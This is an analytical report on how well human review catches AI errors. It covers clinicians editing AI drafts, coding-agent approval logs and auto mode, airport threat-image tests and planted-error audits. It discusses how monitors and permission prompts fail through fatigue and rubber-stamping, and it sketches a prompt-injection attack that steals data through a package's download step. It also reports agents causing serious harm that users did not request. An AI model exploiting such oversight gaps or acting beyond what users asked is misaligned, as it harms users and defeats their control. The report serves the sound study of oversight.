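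In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarized by the medical reference service Epocrates, 20 primary care doctors answered patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with it adequately, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

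These figures show that edit logs can be misleading. If seven to nine doctors sent a faulty draft unedited, and 13 to 15 let the error through, then four to eight doctors edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital's software would have recorded those four to eight as reviewers who made changes.

The simulation had the usual weaknesses of a laboratory study, including a high rate of errors and no real patients. Clinicians in live systems also ignore most drafts, and they may discard the worst ones before editing. But none of the live figures measures the share of errors that doctors catch, so they can't show that doctors do better in practice. Hu and colleagues describe another simulation, with hypothetical cancer patients, in which about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

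Most of the live data come from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may write better drafts, but the drafts still need editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which errors and unnecessary detail still gave doctors extra work. Omissions are a particular problem for reviewers. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, explains that the clinician has to notice that something is missing, with nothing on the page to correct.

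### Feedback drafts for teaching assistants

In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) report a field trial at an American university that combined usage logs with an expert check of the finished work. The trial followed 11 teaching assistants who graded homework in a machine learning course and could also write optional comments to students. Software showed them an AI-drafted comment on about half of the 2,828 submissions, chosen at random, after they had graded the answer.

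The drafts led the assistants to comment more often, by 10.8 percentage points, but assistants with a draft spent about ten seconds longer per submission at this stage.

When assistants with an AI draft wrote a comment, they used the draft 54% of the time. They used it 60% of the time on the first assignment, 78% on the second and 34% on the last. The interviews suggest that the final drop was partly due to tiredness. One assistant said that, toward the end of the semester, they stopped reading the drafts and just graded. People can therefore reject more of an AI's output because they are paying less attention to it, and not only because they are more skeptical of it.

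The average overlap between drafts and final comments was 0.60, where 1 means identical wording. Mahinpei and colleagues interpret this as a sign that assistants adapted the drafts instead of copying them. But the average would also have been about 0.61 if assistants had copied the draft word for word in 54% of comments and written the rest themselves with a chance overlap of 0.15. The spread of the scores would be more informative than their mean. In interviews, several assistants did describe cutting and rewording drafts, so the interpretation may still be right.

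Three course experts then compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which comments had involved AI. They preferred the comment from the AI group in 65 pairs and the other comment in four, mostly by a small margin. They reported no problems, such as invented facts, in either group.

This resembles a sampling audit and is much better evidence about the quality of the comments than the overlap score, but it still falls short of measuring oversight. The researchers matched answers to the same question that had the same grade, so the pairs were not a random sample of all comments. Finding no problems in 105 comments is compatible with a problem rate of up to about 3%. The experts also saw only the finished comments, so they couldn't tell whether the assistants had removed the AI's errors or the drafts had contained none.

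The drafts sometimes worked as a check on the assistants. For 3.9% of submissions with a draft, the assistants said they would have given a lower grade after reading it. Some described errors they had missed but the draft had identified. Nobody independently checked whether the lower grades would have been right, so some assistants may have relied too much on the draft.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

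Logs can also record how long a person took before approving an output. In 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the news organization ProPublica on how doctors at the health insurer Cigna denied claims. A computer system flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on the denials, and former employees said they did so in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

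Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting technology that did not use AI and was meant to speed up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. However, a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. The case is relevant to AI oversight even if the software did not use AI, because a person had to approve a computer's recommendations.

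An average of 1.2 seconds per claim can include very uneven review times. A doctor who studies one claim for a minute and approves 49 others unseen has that average, and so does one who spends a minute glancing over a list of 50. Neither could have read 50 medical records in that time. If the doctors only had to confirm that two codes didn't match, a glance might be enough, but then their approval adds no medical judgment to what the software has already done.

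Very short times are therefore strong evidence that nobody read the material, while longer times are weaker evidence that someone did, because the person may have been doing something else. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft waited a median of 53 seconds between opening the message and starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. The typical draft was about 50 words long, which takes around 13 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so the clinicians had time to read it. We can't tell from these times whether they compared it with the patient's record.

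An organization could use reading speed to set a minimum plausible review time for each kind of output, then count the approvals that fall below it. It should examine the whole distribution of review times, since a reasonable average can hide many instant approvals. Announcing the minimum would probably make the check unreliable, because staff could wait a few seconds before clicking.

### Workers who know someone is counting

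Any target based on usage logs gives people a reason to change the number without changing how well they check. Staff may approve outputs without checking them carefully if managers reward high acceptance rates. They may also reject outputs or reword sentences to look busy if managers treat a low override rate as a sign of laziness.

People may change their behavior even without a target. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through Upwork to identify objects in 50 blurred images. They chose an answer, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A personnel specialist would rate them, and better ratings improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

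| | Reliance on AI hidden | Reliance on AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers who knew that the specialist could see their switches rejected more of the AI's recommendations, which would look like greater vigilance in a usage log, but they made more mistakes. They took slightly longer over their first answers, though those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Almog simulated the other group rejecting a random 14% of the recommendations they had accepted, and their accuracy gain from AI fell almost to the level of the workers whose switches were visible.

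The workers apparently worried that accepting the AI's answers would make them look unsure of their own judgment. They could choose one strength for the employer to mention in public feedback. Among workers who expected the feedback to mention their use of AI as well, 26% chose confidence in their judgment, compared with 12% of those whose reliance on it was hidden. The worry had some basis, since rehired workers who rated one another's results deducted slightly more for three accepted AI recommendations than for one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on picking accurate partners.

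The AI in this experiment did much better than the 55% workers scored on their own, so rejecting more of its advice was bound to worsen their results unless they chose well which advice to reject. With a less reliable AI, the same reluctance might have prevented some mistakes. Scrutiny can also lead people to follow more advice, as it did with the judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before an election.

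Employers can't easily solve the problem by explaining that only accuracy matters. It persisted in Almog's study even though workers knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurately they would do the same task with the same AI. Telling some workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record made no difference either.

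## How users approve and interrupt coding agents

Coding agents run commands, edit and delete files, and contact other computers. Some of these actions leave no trace in the finished code. For example, an agent could read a file of passwords, send its contents elsewhere and still produce a flawless program. Because reviewing the code is not enough to catch such actions, many agents ask for permission before doing anything that could cause damage.

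Most of the published data concern Anthropic's Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent stops for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Users can write allow rules, which approve certain kinds of command in advance, or turn off the prompts altogether. In auto mode, a separate AI check reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent can also present a plan for approval before it starts, and the user can interrupt it while it works in any mode.

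The logs count these events in different units. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command. A turn is everything the agent does from a user's message until it next stops, and a session usually contains several turns.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions in advance in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

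Anthropic suggests that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. To see whether the change of mode could explain all the extra interruptions, let m be the share of turns that users interrupt in manual sessions and a the share in auto-approved ones. If neither rate changed with experience, and all sessions had the same number of turns, then

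0.8·m + 0.2·a = 5%

0.6·m + 0.4·a = 9%

The solution is m = 1% and a = 21%. Such a large gap is hard to believe, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within the same mode. They may be watching more closely or attempting harder tasks that need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Users sometimes interrupt a coding agent for reasons other than catching an error. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds.

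The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. People who use an agent that much probably differ from those who try it and leave, and this difference alone can make the auto-approval rate rise with experience. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80 continue to 750 sessions, the rate rises from 20% to 43% without anyone changing their habits. Anthropic could check for this by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

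Anthropic also studied its public API, the interface through which other companies build agents on its models. It estimated that humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic used Claude to classify each call from its context. Because this method sometimes detected a human where there was none, Anthropic treats the estimates as upper bounds. Involvement is a much weaker standard than oversight because a person can take part in a task without checking the agent's actions.

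*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, gathered almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. This is similar to Anthropic's figure for new users, although people who publish their logs may not be typical. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted, whereas Anthropic had found the opposite.

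After about 46% of prompts, users pushed back in their next message by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Pushback was about ten times as common as interruption, and a study that counted only approvals and interruptions would miss it. But users can push back often and still miss many problems. They pushed back about equally often whether or not the agent wrote nearly all the code. Yet an automated scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when people and agents wrote it together. The projects may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that users were checking less carefully.

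### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading.

An approval rate can't establish that by itself, because most requests may be harmless. Software doesn't get tired, yet the automated reviewer OpenAI uses for its agent, Codex, approves around 99% of requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage, and the other 720 would have required a person's approval.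 The automated reviewer refused seven of those 720. In four cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask the user. Cursor reports that its automated check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. These reviewers see different mixes of requests, so their rates aren't directly comparable with one another or with the 97%.

The rejected plans are better evidence that users pay attention to at least some of what they are asked to approve. A plan usually comes once, near the start of a task, and describes the work in ordinary language, while permission prompts can come dozens of times in a session and often contain a technical command. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

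The 97% also excludes actions that users had approved in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules nearly as broad, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules. So between a quarter and a half of active users had given the agent almost unlimited permission while still appearing to use manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

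An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%, so refusals may have fallen by more than half since then. Allow rules should have lowered the approval rate, because they remove routine requests and leave a larger share of doubtful ones. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, and the mix of users may have changed.

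### Monitoring or inattention

In February, Anthropic argued that its experienced users had moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent. In August, it described users' approvals as habitual. Both may be true, since someone can approve prompts out of habit and still step in when the agent goes in the wrong direction.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that routine approvals encourage quick, shallow decisions. They also argue that people who rarely need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing, so they are poorly prepared when they have to step in. The paper draws mainly on research into older kinds of automation and on early studies of AI users, and doesn't measure how often people catch an agent's errors.

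Two recent surveys support parts of both accounts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary. A high overall approval rate is less worrying if people concentrate on the dangerous requests.

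*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, but they didn't use more safeguards. Those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. This may be because they used agents more, although the association remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used them.

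The reasons these developers gave for intervening may help reconcile the two accounts. The most common reason, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction. Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. Users may be checking whether the agent is doing the right task but paying much less attention to whether it is doing it safely. However, these are self-reports, and users can't report stopping dangerous commands they didn't notice.

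The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users intervene more often overall, because users in manual mode can also refuse commands, and the logs count refusals separately. If a turn contains five prompts and the user refuses each with a probability of 3%, 14% of turns will include at least one refusal. A user who switches to auto-approval and interrupts 9% of turns may then be intervening less than before. Refusals probably cluster in particular turns, which would make the figure lower than 14%.

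More detailed logs could help distinguish monitoring from inattention:

| What researchers could measure | If experienced users are monitoring | If their attention has lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions that users stop | Steady or rising with experience | Falling with experience |
| Timing of interruptions | Soon after the agent goes wrong | Late, or unrelated to its errors |
| Time taken to answer a prompt | Longer for risky commands | Short for all commands |
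| Whether the agent's window is visible | Usually, while it works | Often not |

The most important measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that users stop. An audit of randomly chosen sessions could measure it if the audit included auto-approved sessions and compared tasks of similar difficulty. Serious harm is rare, so the audit would have to be very large. Researchers can use a smaller sample if they plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

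### Checks that leave no record

In a June 2026 study, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers about how they oversaw agents. The researchers describe four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Counts of approvals and interruptions mostly reflect what users do while the agent is working, but these developers rarely watched it. Most never looked at its reasoning as it worked, and they noticed trouble from rough signs such as an unusually long run.

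This is inconclusive evidence against the idea that experienced users monitor agents closely. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers were giving agents fairly small tasks that left little to watch. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. One developer maintained a file of instructions that explained the project to the agent, and another kept a list of things it must never delete. Developers also broke large tasks into pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the hardest few lines themselves. If this preparation prevents an error, the log records the approval but not why the action was safe.

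Developers also checked the agent's work afterwards, often in other software. They compared the old and new code, ran tests, or gave a second agent the same prompt to see whether the answers agreed. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, yet both could have an approval rate close to 100%.

Some of these checks were weak. Several developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and several took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. That makes the 39% of rejected plans less reassuring, because a careful review of the plan won't reveal that the agent later departed from it. Even a complete record of what people read would not show whether they understood it. Another developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after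 reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm that occurred under manual approval and auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant deleting rows from a live company database, and 10 meant irreversible damage to a whole company.

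Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested. The post doesn't give the number of sessions in either group, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

Users chose their own mode, and their choices may have depended on how dangerous their work was. Developers who give an agent access to a live database, where it could delete rows, have good reason to keep manual approval. This would make manual sessions look more harmful even if auto mode offered no extra protection. But people may also choose auto mode for long tasks that give the agent more opportunities to do damage, and then the comparison would understate auto mode's benefit.

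Users may never have been asked to approve some of the harmful actions in manual sessions. In manual mode, broad allow rules let commands run without a prompt, but auto mode suspends those rules and checks the commands. Unless Anthropic excluded sessions with such rules, part of the gap between the modes may reflect the difference between an automated check and no check.

Restricting the data to flagged sessions is also a problem, because the safety system may flag sessions in the two modes at different rates. For example, if it flags dangerous attempts that auto mode has already blocked, the auto mode group will contain many sessions in which nothing bad happened. The table shows how much this could matter.

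| Per 100,000 sessions (flag counts invented) | Manual approval | Auto mode, flagged more often | Auto mode, flagged less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 | 500 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 | 12 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Both auto mode columns match the published 2.4%. In one, serious harm is as common as under manual approval, and in the other it is about a fifth as common. Anthropic could help show which column is closer to the truth by publishing the share of all sessions its system flagged in each mode. It would also have to grade some unflagged sessions, since the system may miss harm more often in one mode than in the other.

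The need for consent to share data could also bias the gap between manual approval and auto mode. Developers who guard confidential code may refuse to share their data, and they may also read permission prompts more carefully. If so, less careful people would be overrepresented in the remaining manual sessions, making manual approval look worse than it is. The effect on the gap could be small if careful users of auto mode refuse just as often.

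The grading model had to classify whether the user had asked for an action, which is especially difficult under manual approval. Suppose an agent proposes deleting some records, and the user understands the proposal and approves it. The grader might still count the deletion as unrequested because the agent suggested it, which would inflate the figure for manual sessions. If the grader instead treated every approval as an explicit request, it would leave out the harm that careless approval allows.

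The grader may also share the weaknesses of the automated check. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that an early version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. If the grading model made the same error, it would classify such actions as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. Human graders who didn't know which mode each session had used would be less likely to make this mistake.

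Anthropic published the comparison in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default. It chose the period, the scales and the results to publish, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. The gap is consistent across severity levels, which is some reassurance that Anthropic didn't just pick a convenient cutoff. OpenAI's data on Codex raise the same concern. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that every number in a study of Codex's growth came from OpenAI. Companies are often the only ones with access to the full logs, but they could let outside researchers choose the sample and grade it.

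The 6.3% and 2.4% are therefore weak evidence about how much safer auto mode is, but they give some reason to doubt that manual approval, as people usually practise it, is safer. Willison also accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, though he notes that the check still lets some harmful actions through. None of this shows that auto mode is better than careful review. Anthropic conceded in its earlier post that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

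### A new default in August 2026

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode for customers on its Pro, Max and Team plans who had not set a different default. Before then, new users who kept the default settings approved each action by hand. A jump in sessions without manual approval after that date would therefore not show that people trusted the agent more, and researchers can't extend the trends from the February study past it without accounting for the change.

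The approval rate also means something different now that an automated check handles some requests. Suppose users would have approved 970 of 1,000 prompts under the old default. If the check now handles 900 harmless requests from those 970, users see only the other 100 prompts and approve 70 of them. The approval rate falls from 97% to 70%, even though users are reading no more carefully than before.

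The people who use manual mode have also changed. Many used to be there because they had never changed the setting, and those who remain are more likely to have chosen it. If Anthropic repeated its comparison of flagged sessions, manual approval might look safer only because its users were more careful. An October update to the August post announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps the following week, so logs from those products will have a similar break.

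The change could still serve as a natural experiment. Auto mode initially remained optional for Enterprise customers, so Anthropic could compare the change in their rate of serious harm with the change among customers who got the new default. The comparison would have to include everyone on the affected plans, even those who switched back, because counting only people who kept auto mode would reintroduce self-selection. But Enterprise customers do different work, and their rate of harm may have followed a different trend even without the new default. Rolling out the change in random order would have avoided this problem.

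## Planted errors as a test of reviewers

A planted error is a known fault that someone inserts on purpose to see whether the reviewer catches it. Usage logs can't show a catch rate because they don't record which outputs were wrong. An organization that plants the errors itself already knows which ones they are, so it only has to count:

catch rate = planted errors the reviewer stopped / planted errors the reviewer saw

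Researchers who plant errors can choose the kind of error and when it appears, unlike those who study accidental faults. The results apply to the AI's own errors only if the planted ones are about as hard to spot and people check no more carefully than they would without the test. Airports have the most experience with both problems.

### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons, but real bombs are so rare that airports can't tell from ordinary work how many a screener would miss. Threat image projection adds a prerecorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag while the screener is looking at it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an early version that could also display an entire fictional bag. It logged each screener's responses, which officials planned to collect every three months.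 Like screeners, many people who check an AI's work look through a long run of harmless items for a rare dangerous one.

A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projected image. If not, staff inspect the bag further. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) report in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a screener who doesn't respond in time sees a message that they missed a projected image.

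Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew about it. The researchers compared the results with covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the auditor's item.

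Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests but a larger share of the projected ones, so projected images overstate how many real threats screeners would find, though they can still help identify better and worse screeners. They also provided only a catch rate, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. The system recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those broke rules about liquids or electronics, so that number couldn't be used to measure false alarms.

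Chance has a large effect on one person's score, because some images are much easier than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If r₁ is the reliability of a single image, the reliability of a score based on n images is

rₙ = n·r₁ / (1 + (n − 1)·r₁)

In the first six months of the data, a score had to be based on 93 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, which implies an r₁ of about 0.024, and on 357 images to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. By the last six months, reaching 0.7 took 189 images, because most screeners were catching nearly everything and their scores differed less. The screeners may have become better at finding threats, or may have learned to recognize the images.

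### Why people miss rare targets

Airports also use projected threats to counter the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage search in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that there is no target. They also become less willing to report one, so they raise fewer false alarms and catch a smaller share of targets.

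The effect seems to occur in hospitals too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a study in which researchers slipped known cases into a radiology practice's ordinary breast screening work. This raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. None of the radiologists reported recognizing an inserted case, and they missed a larger share of cancers than six of them did in a laboratory session where cancers were common.

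Screeners can miss even more during long sessions. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research center, describes a study of projected images at working checkpoints in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The European Union lets screeners inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

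Planting extra targets can improve detection, but mainly of targets similar to the planted ones. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for a T or an O among similar letters. The researchers added trials with a known target, which was the same letter in 80% of them. In the ordinary trials, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. If this carries over to AI oversight, planting invented citations in legal drafts would help reviewers notice other invented citations but might do little to help them notice a wrong date.

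Planted errors may also increase false alarms. Chen and Howe added so many known targets that the share of images with a target rose from 4% to 44%. The catch rate and false alarms were both higher than when two people checked each image, and there was no convincing sign that people had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. The letter experiments found no increase in false alarms, possibly because the tasks and the number of extra targets were different.

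Even a small increase in the false override rate would matter when an AI is usually right. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, and planted errors raise the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 70% and the false override rate from 1% to 3%. In every 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would catch two more errors and reject about 20 more correct outputs.

### Fake-looking images and easy bags

Screeners have said they sometimes recognize projected threats because the images look artificial. A bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at a strange angle to everything else in the tray. If screeners relied on these flaws, their scores would be a poor measure of their ability to find real weapons.

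In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on projected images from a working airport. Threats shown at strange angles were easier to find. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because people notice this flaw only after they have found the threat. About one image in six had a strange angle, and the researchers estimate that correcting the angles would lower the airport's detection rate by only about one percentage point.

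Leaving out easy bags, such as a tray with a few loose items, made much more difference, lowering detection by about ten points. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so the airport's overall score was too high. Anyone planting errors in AI output should therefore worry at least as much about whether the errors are too easy to spot as about whether they look fake.

Critics also note that projected threats appear far more often than real bombs, so the score measures how screeners perform when they expect to see a weapon several times an hour. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only encounter fictional threats may assume a bag is safe as soon as the system indicates that their alarm was not caused by a projected image. They recommend frequent covert tests with real items so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

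### One dangerous command per tester

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that used a planted error to test how people supervise a coding agent. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured.

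Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 11.6% to 15.8%). Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937, or 89.0%. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
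| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring commands to pass both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check would have raised that share by only 0.6 percentage points.

This is less than it would have been if the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a ratio for measuring whether an AI that writes software and the reviewer who checks it tend to fail on the same faults. Applied to two reviewers, the ratio compares the number of commands both missed with the number expected if they had missed commands independently. The testers and the check both missed 110 commands, compared with an expected 100 or so (910 × 116 / 1,053), so the ratio is 1.1. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Presumably some commands showed fewer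 signs of trouble, which made both the testers and the check more likely to miss them, so the testers helped least where a second review mattered most.

Catch rates alone can't show which reviewer is better overall, because a check that blocked everything would have a 100% catch rate. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in the experiment. It reports that the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, but not how many of those blocks were justified.

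The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed the same. This fits the fall in detection at busy airport checkpoints. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to get theirs late, and some of the fall would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

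### Strangers' code and real projects

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where none of their own code was at risk, and they may have reasonably assumed that a mistake would do no harm. People could be more careful when an agent asks to delete their own files, so the 13.6% figure may understate how often developers would refuse such a command in real projects.

It may also be too high. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them. The command was clearly dangerous, and every session contained such a command, which is probably much more often than developers see one in ordinary work. The 97% approval rate in real use is also consistent with careless checking.

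The net effect of these differences is unknown, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for any particular team. But the effect would have to be very large to make manual approval a dependable safeguard. If developers were four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command in their own projects, they would still approve nearly half of such commands.

Willison found the result believable, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real". He was more cautious about separate tests in which auto mode stopped every attempt to hijack the agent with malicious instructions, and asked for independent confirmation. He described an attack in which a software package tells the agent to download model files before running its tests, and the download program secretly steals data. Nothing in that command looks dangerous, so an experiment with clearly dangerous commands provides little evidence of how often people or an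 automated check would catch one like it.

### How often to plant errors

An organization could get better evidence by planting errors in its staff's real work. The time this takes depends on how many errors it needs, how much each person reviews and how often it plants one:

working days = planted errors needed / (reviews per day × share of reviews with a planted error)

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs a day, and one in every 500 contains a planted error. The reviewer will see a planted error about every five working days, so collecting 30 of them will take 30 / (100 × 1/500) = 150 working days, or about seven months. The table compares this with higher rates. Its last column is based on an AI that gets 1% of outputs wrong, not counting the planted errors.

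| Share of reviews with a planted error | Working days for 30 | Working days for 100 | Outputs with any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 150 | 500 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 2.9%, as at the European airport | about 10 | about 34 | 3.9% |

Planting more errors saves time but makes errors more common. The reviewer sees only slightly more errors than usual at a rate of one in 500, but almost four times as many at the airport's rate, which may make the reviewer more alert.

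Thirty planted errors also give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 18 has a rate of 60%, with a confidence interval from about 42% to 75%. If reviewers differ as much as the airport screeners did, a score based on 30 errors would have a reliability of only about 0.43, far too low to justify disciplining anyone. Measuring a team makes more sense. Ten reviewers would together see 30 planted errors in 15 working days, even if only one item in 500 contained one.

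The organization also needs the false override rate, which it can get from a random audit of ordinary outputs. Otherwise a team could improve its score by rejecting more outputs, whether or not they contain errors.

### Realistic faults that can't do damage

The best source of planted errors is probably the AI's own past mistakes. An organization can collect these through random audits, which also find mistakes that reviewers missed, and plant similar ones in new outputs.

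Those audits can also show whether the planted errors are realistic. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors but only 40% of the AI's own errors, the planted ones are too easy or too recognizable. Ghanem's ratio divides the miss rate for the AI's own errors by the miss rate for planted errors, which in this example is 60% divided by 20%, or 3.

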